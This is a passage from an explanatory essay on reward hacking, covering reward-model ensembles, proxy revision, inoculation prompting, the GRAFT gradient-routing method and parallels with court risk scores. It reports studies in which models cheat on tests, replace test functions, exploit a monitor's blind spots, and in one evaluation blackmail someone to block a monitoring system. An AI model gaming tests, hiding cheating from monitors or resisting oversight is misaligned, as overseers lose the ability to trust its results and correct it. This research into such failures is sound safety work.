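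An ensemble can detect only the errors on which its members differ. If each member's error has a variance of 0.25, half shared by all members and half independent, averaging five members reduces the variance to 0.15, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.126. The shared half keeps the variance from falling below 0.125, however many members are averaged.

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble does not solve this problem either. In the earlier example, a reward model trained on short answers learned to score answers by their length. If five models all learn this rule, they will each give a worthless 1,000-word answer a score of 10. The lowest score is then 10, and because the models agree completely, their disagreement gives no warning that the score is wrong.

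In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were trained separately from the first stage, in which a model learns from general text, than when they differed only in the later training on comparisons. But neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the members sometimes made similar mistakes. Using different data, or raters with different blind spots, should help more than adding models trained on the same comparisons.

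### Revising the objective as the system acts

The theorems about omitted values assume that the proxy stays fixed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* lists three ways a system could keep learning what people want. The designer can react to what the system does, the system can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can learn from its surroundings.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a scheme in which a person periodically gives the system a new proxy that still covers only a few attributes. In its strongest form, the scheme also requires the system to leave attributes outside the current proxy unchanged, which stops it from taking resources from them.

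Their content recommender shows how this can succeed. It starts with revenue and quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. The person first asks it to maximise revenue plus diversity while leaving the other two alone, and both move to 5 within the same limit on users' attention. The person then asks for quality plus well-being, which also move to 5. Using these two incomplete proxies in turn reaches the best possible utility of 20, whereas a fixed proxy of revenue plus quality ended at 14.1.

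To choose these proxies, the person has to know which attributes are now worth more than the resources they use and which are worth less. This is easier than writing a complete objective because it requires only local comparisons. But the person must be able to observe every attribute that matters, including those no current proxy includes. For example, if nobody can tell how community well-being is changing, revising the proxy will not protect it.

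The timing of reviews matters most when the system also changes the other attributes. Suppose revenue and quality, under the fixed proxy, each rise by one point a month from a starting value of 1. Utility rises from 16 to 20 in four months, then falls back to 16 by the end of the sixth. Someone who checked only at the start and after six months would conclude that nothing had changed. Watching the proxy would not reveal the decline, because the proxy rises throughout. Reviews should therefore measure the omitted values and be more frequent when the system acts faster.

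Revision can restore variety to a recommender's feed, but it comes too late if the loss is permanent, such as the months someone spent in jail. It may also come too late if the system has changed the judgement or the instruments people use to check it, as with a recommender that shifts its users' tastes or the imagined coding agent that alters its simulator. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model within days because users could see the flattery and the company still had the previous version.

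### Asking for the bad behaviour in training

Two newer methods leave the flawed reward in place and try to change what the model learns from it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues developed one of them, inoculation prompting, for models that learn from examples of bad behaviour (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025). Developers openly ask for the bad behaviour in the training prompts, then remove that instruction when they deploy the model. If the examples contain code that cheats on its tests, the instruction can be to "hard-code the solution to pass the tests".

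Prompting a model to cheat during training is meant to make it less likely to learn to cheat by default. Across four settings, Wichers and colleagues found that this method reduced the unwanted behaviour without greatly reducing the desired skills. Prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training also reduced it more when used during training, so developers can compare candidate prompts beforehand using little compute.

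The method can also work in reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own cheats. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters arithmetic puzzles with a loophole in the tests. During training, an added sentence pointed to the loophole, and both models exploited it in nearly 100 percent of attempts. Once the researchers removed the sentence, the cheating almost disappeared.

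Inoculation may also stop cheating from spreading to worse behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. Without inoculation, models that learned to cheat also did worse on tests of wider misconduct, such as blackmailing someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system. With a prompt that described cheating as acceptable in this case, models still learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat. This fits the earlier Anthropic finding that strict prohibitions made sabotage more likely.

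Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before this training began. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended this view in debate, but training on the coding problems still made it misbehave more widely. All four runs with the documents had worse misconduct scores than all five runs without documents or inoculation. If the documents made no difference, a separation this complete in this direction would happen by chance once in 126 times. The model's stated view of cheating was therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat would affect its other behaviour.

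The evidence for inoculation prompts is also mixed. Jose and Stastny cite another 2026 replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined GPT-4.1 models trained to write insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Earlier work had found that using this instruction in training reduced misbehaviour in standard tests. But the models still misbehaved under some other instructions, including a harmless one. The training may have tied the bad behaviour to certain prompts, so tests without those prompts would miss it.

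### Confining what the model learns from cheating

The other method acts on the parameters that store the behaviour. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, warns that lowering the reward whenever an automatic monitor catches a model cheating can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The penalty makes the monitor part of the proxy, which then omits whatever the monitor fails to detect.

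The method in Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, comes from the same October project, which the MATS research programme funded and an Anthropic researcher co-advised. They call it GRAFT. It leaves the original model's parameters fixed and adds two sets of new ones, a "retain" set and a "forget" set. Training then works as follows:

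- When the monitor flags an attempt as cheating, training updates only the forget set.
- When the monitor flags nothing, training updates both sets.
- At intervals, the model practises with the retain set alone, in the main experiment on programming problems without the loophole.
- After training, the developers remove the forget set.

The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding its cheating.

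The main test used the puzzles from *Countdown-Code* and a model with 8 billion parameters. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returned a solution and the function that tested it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule that each number is used once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The researchers' monitor detected only the first method.

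With a penalty for detected cheats, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the rule about numbers in about 26 percent of attempts. Developers who relied on the monitor would have believed the model no longer cheated. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38 percent of attempts during training, but cheating of every kind fell almost to zero after the researchers removed the forget set. In a version where cheating was impossible, its success rate on the puzzles was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When both sets learned from every attempt, removing one still left cheating at about 22 percent, so most of the reduction came from the separation.

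Inoculation prompting reduced cheating in this experiment but did not eliminate it, a weaker result than *Countdown-Code* reported. The model here had first learned from examples that included some cheating, which may explain the difference. In a variant where only half the puzzles allowed cheating, GRAFT and inoculation prompting did equally well.

Ward and colleagues also tested a much smaller model on six simpler tasks. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and the faulty reward gave a bonus for words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor detected every bonus word except "indeed". Penalties produced a model that constantly wrote "indeed", while GRAFT kept both detected and undetected cheating low.

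In reinforcement learning, this may be because a model already earning rewards from a detected cheat gains little by finding another. That explanation does not apply to an experiment in which a 32-billion-parameter model learned from a fixed set of programming examples, half of which involved cheating. The researchers labelled a fifth of those cheats. When they told the model to subvert its tasks, it did not cheat on any of 99 new tasks, whereas a model trained only on honest examples cheated on about 30 percent. Without that instruction, most methods led to little cheating, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run. A model that ignores an instruction to cheat may also be ignoring what its user wants.

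GRAFT often improves performance on the intended task less than a penalty does, because some useful learning ends up in the forget set and disappears with it. It fails if the model comes to cheat on every attempt, because no honest work remains to reinforce. It also fails if nothing the forget set learns from detected cheats applies to undetected ones. Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail, and used monitors with simple blind spots. They have not tested GRAFT in reinforcement learning with another language model as the monitor, which is how a developer would probably use it.

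### What transfers between court scores and language models

A better label may last longer in a court risk score than in a language model. Training a risk score does not search for ways to exploit the label, so a score trained on a sound measure of crime would probably stay useful for years. When developers repair a language model's reward, training immediately starts to search the new version for errors to exploit. But courts would find it harder than the hospital to change the label, because court records omit crimes that led to no arrest. Surveys can help estimate how many crimes are missing, but not which defendants committed them. Dropping inputs that mainly predict policing is often more practical than changing the label.

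Optimising less has no direct equivalent in fitting a risk score. Stopping the fitting early would make the score worse at predicting arrests without making arrests a better measure of crime. Courts can instead limit how much a score changes their decisions, as judges' discretion already does. A quantiliser would be unacceptable in court because choosing at random among similar defendants violates the principle that like cases should be treated alike, whereas picking at random among a language model's good answers wrongs nobody.

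An ensemble of risk scores would have a severe form of the weakness that ensembles of reward models have, because every member would learn from the same arrest records and reproduce the same pattern of policing. Disagreement between the members could still identify defendants unlike those in the training data, and a judge should give those defendants' scores less weight.

Inoculation prompting has a rough counterpart for court scores. Developers could include the intensity of policing as an input during training, so that it accounts for some of the arrests, and then set it to the same value for every defendant when they use the score. In Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' simplified model, this would undo the damage from adding the neighbourhood as an input, but the score would predict crime no better than if the neighbourhood had been left out.

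Risk scores used in courts take much longer to revise than language models. A developer can compare two versions of a language model within hours and restore the old one if the new one is worse. If a score predicts arrests over two years, a court must wait at least two years to find out whether a change helped, and it cannot observe whether defendants who stay in jail would have been arrested if released. A court that wants to learn from its mistakes must therefore release some of the people its score rates as high-risk, or study judges who do.
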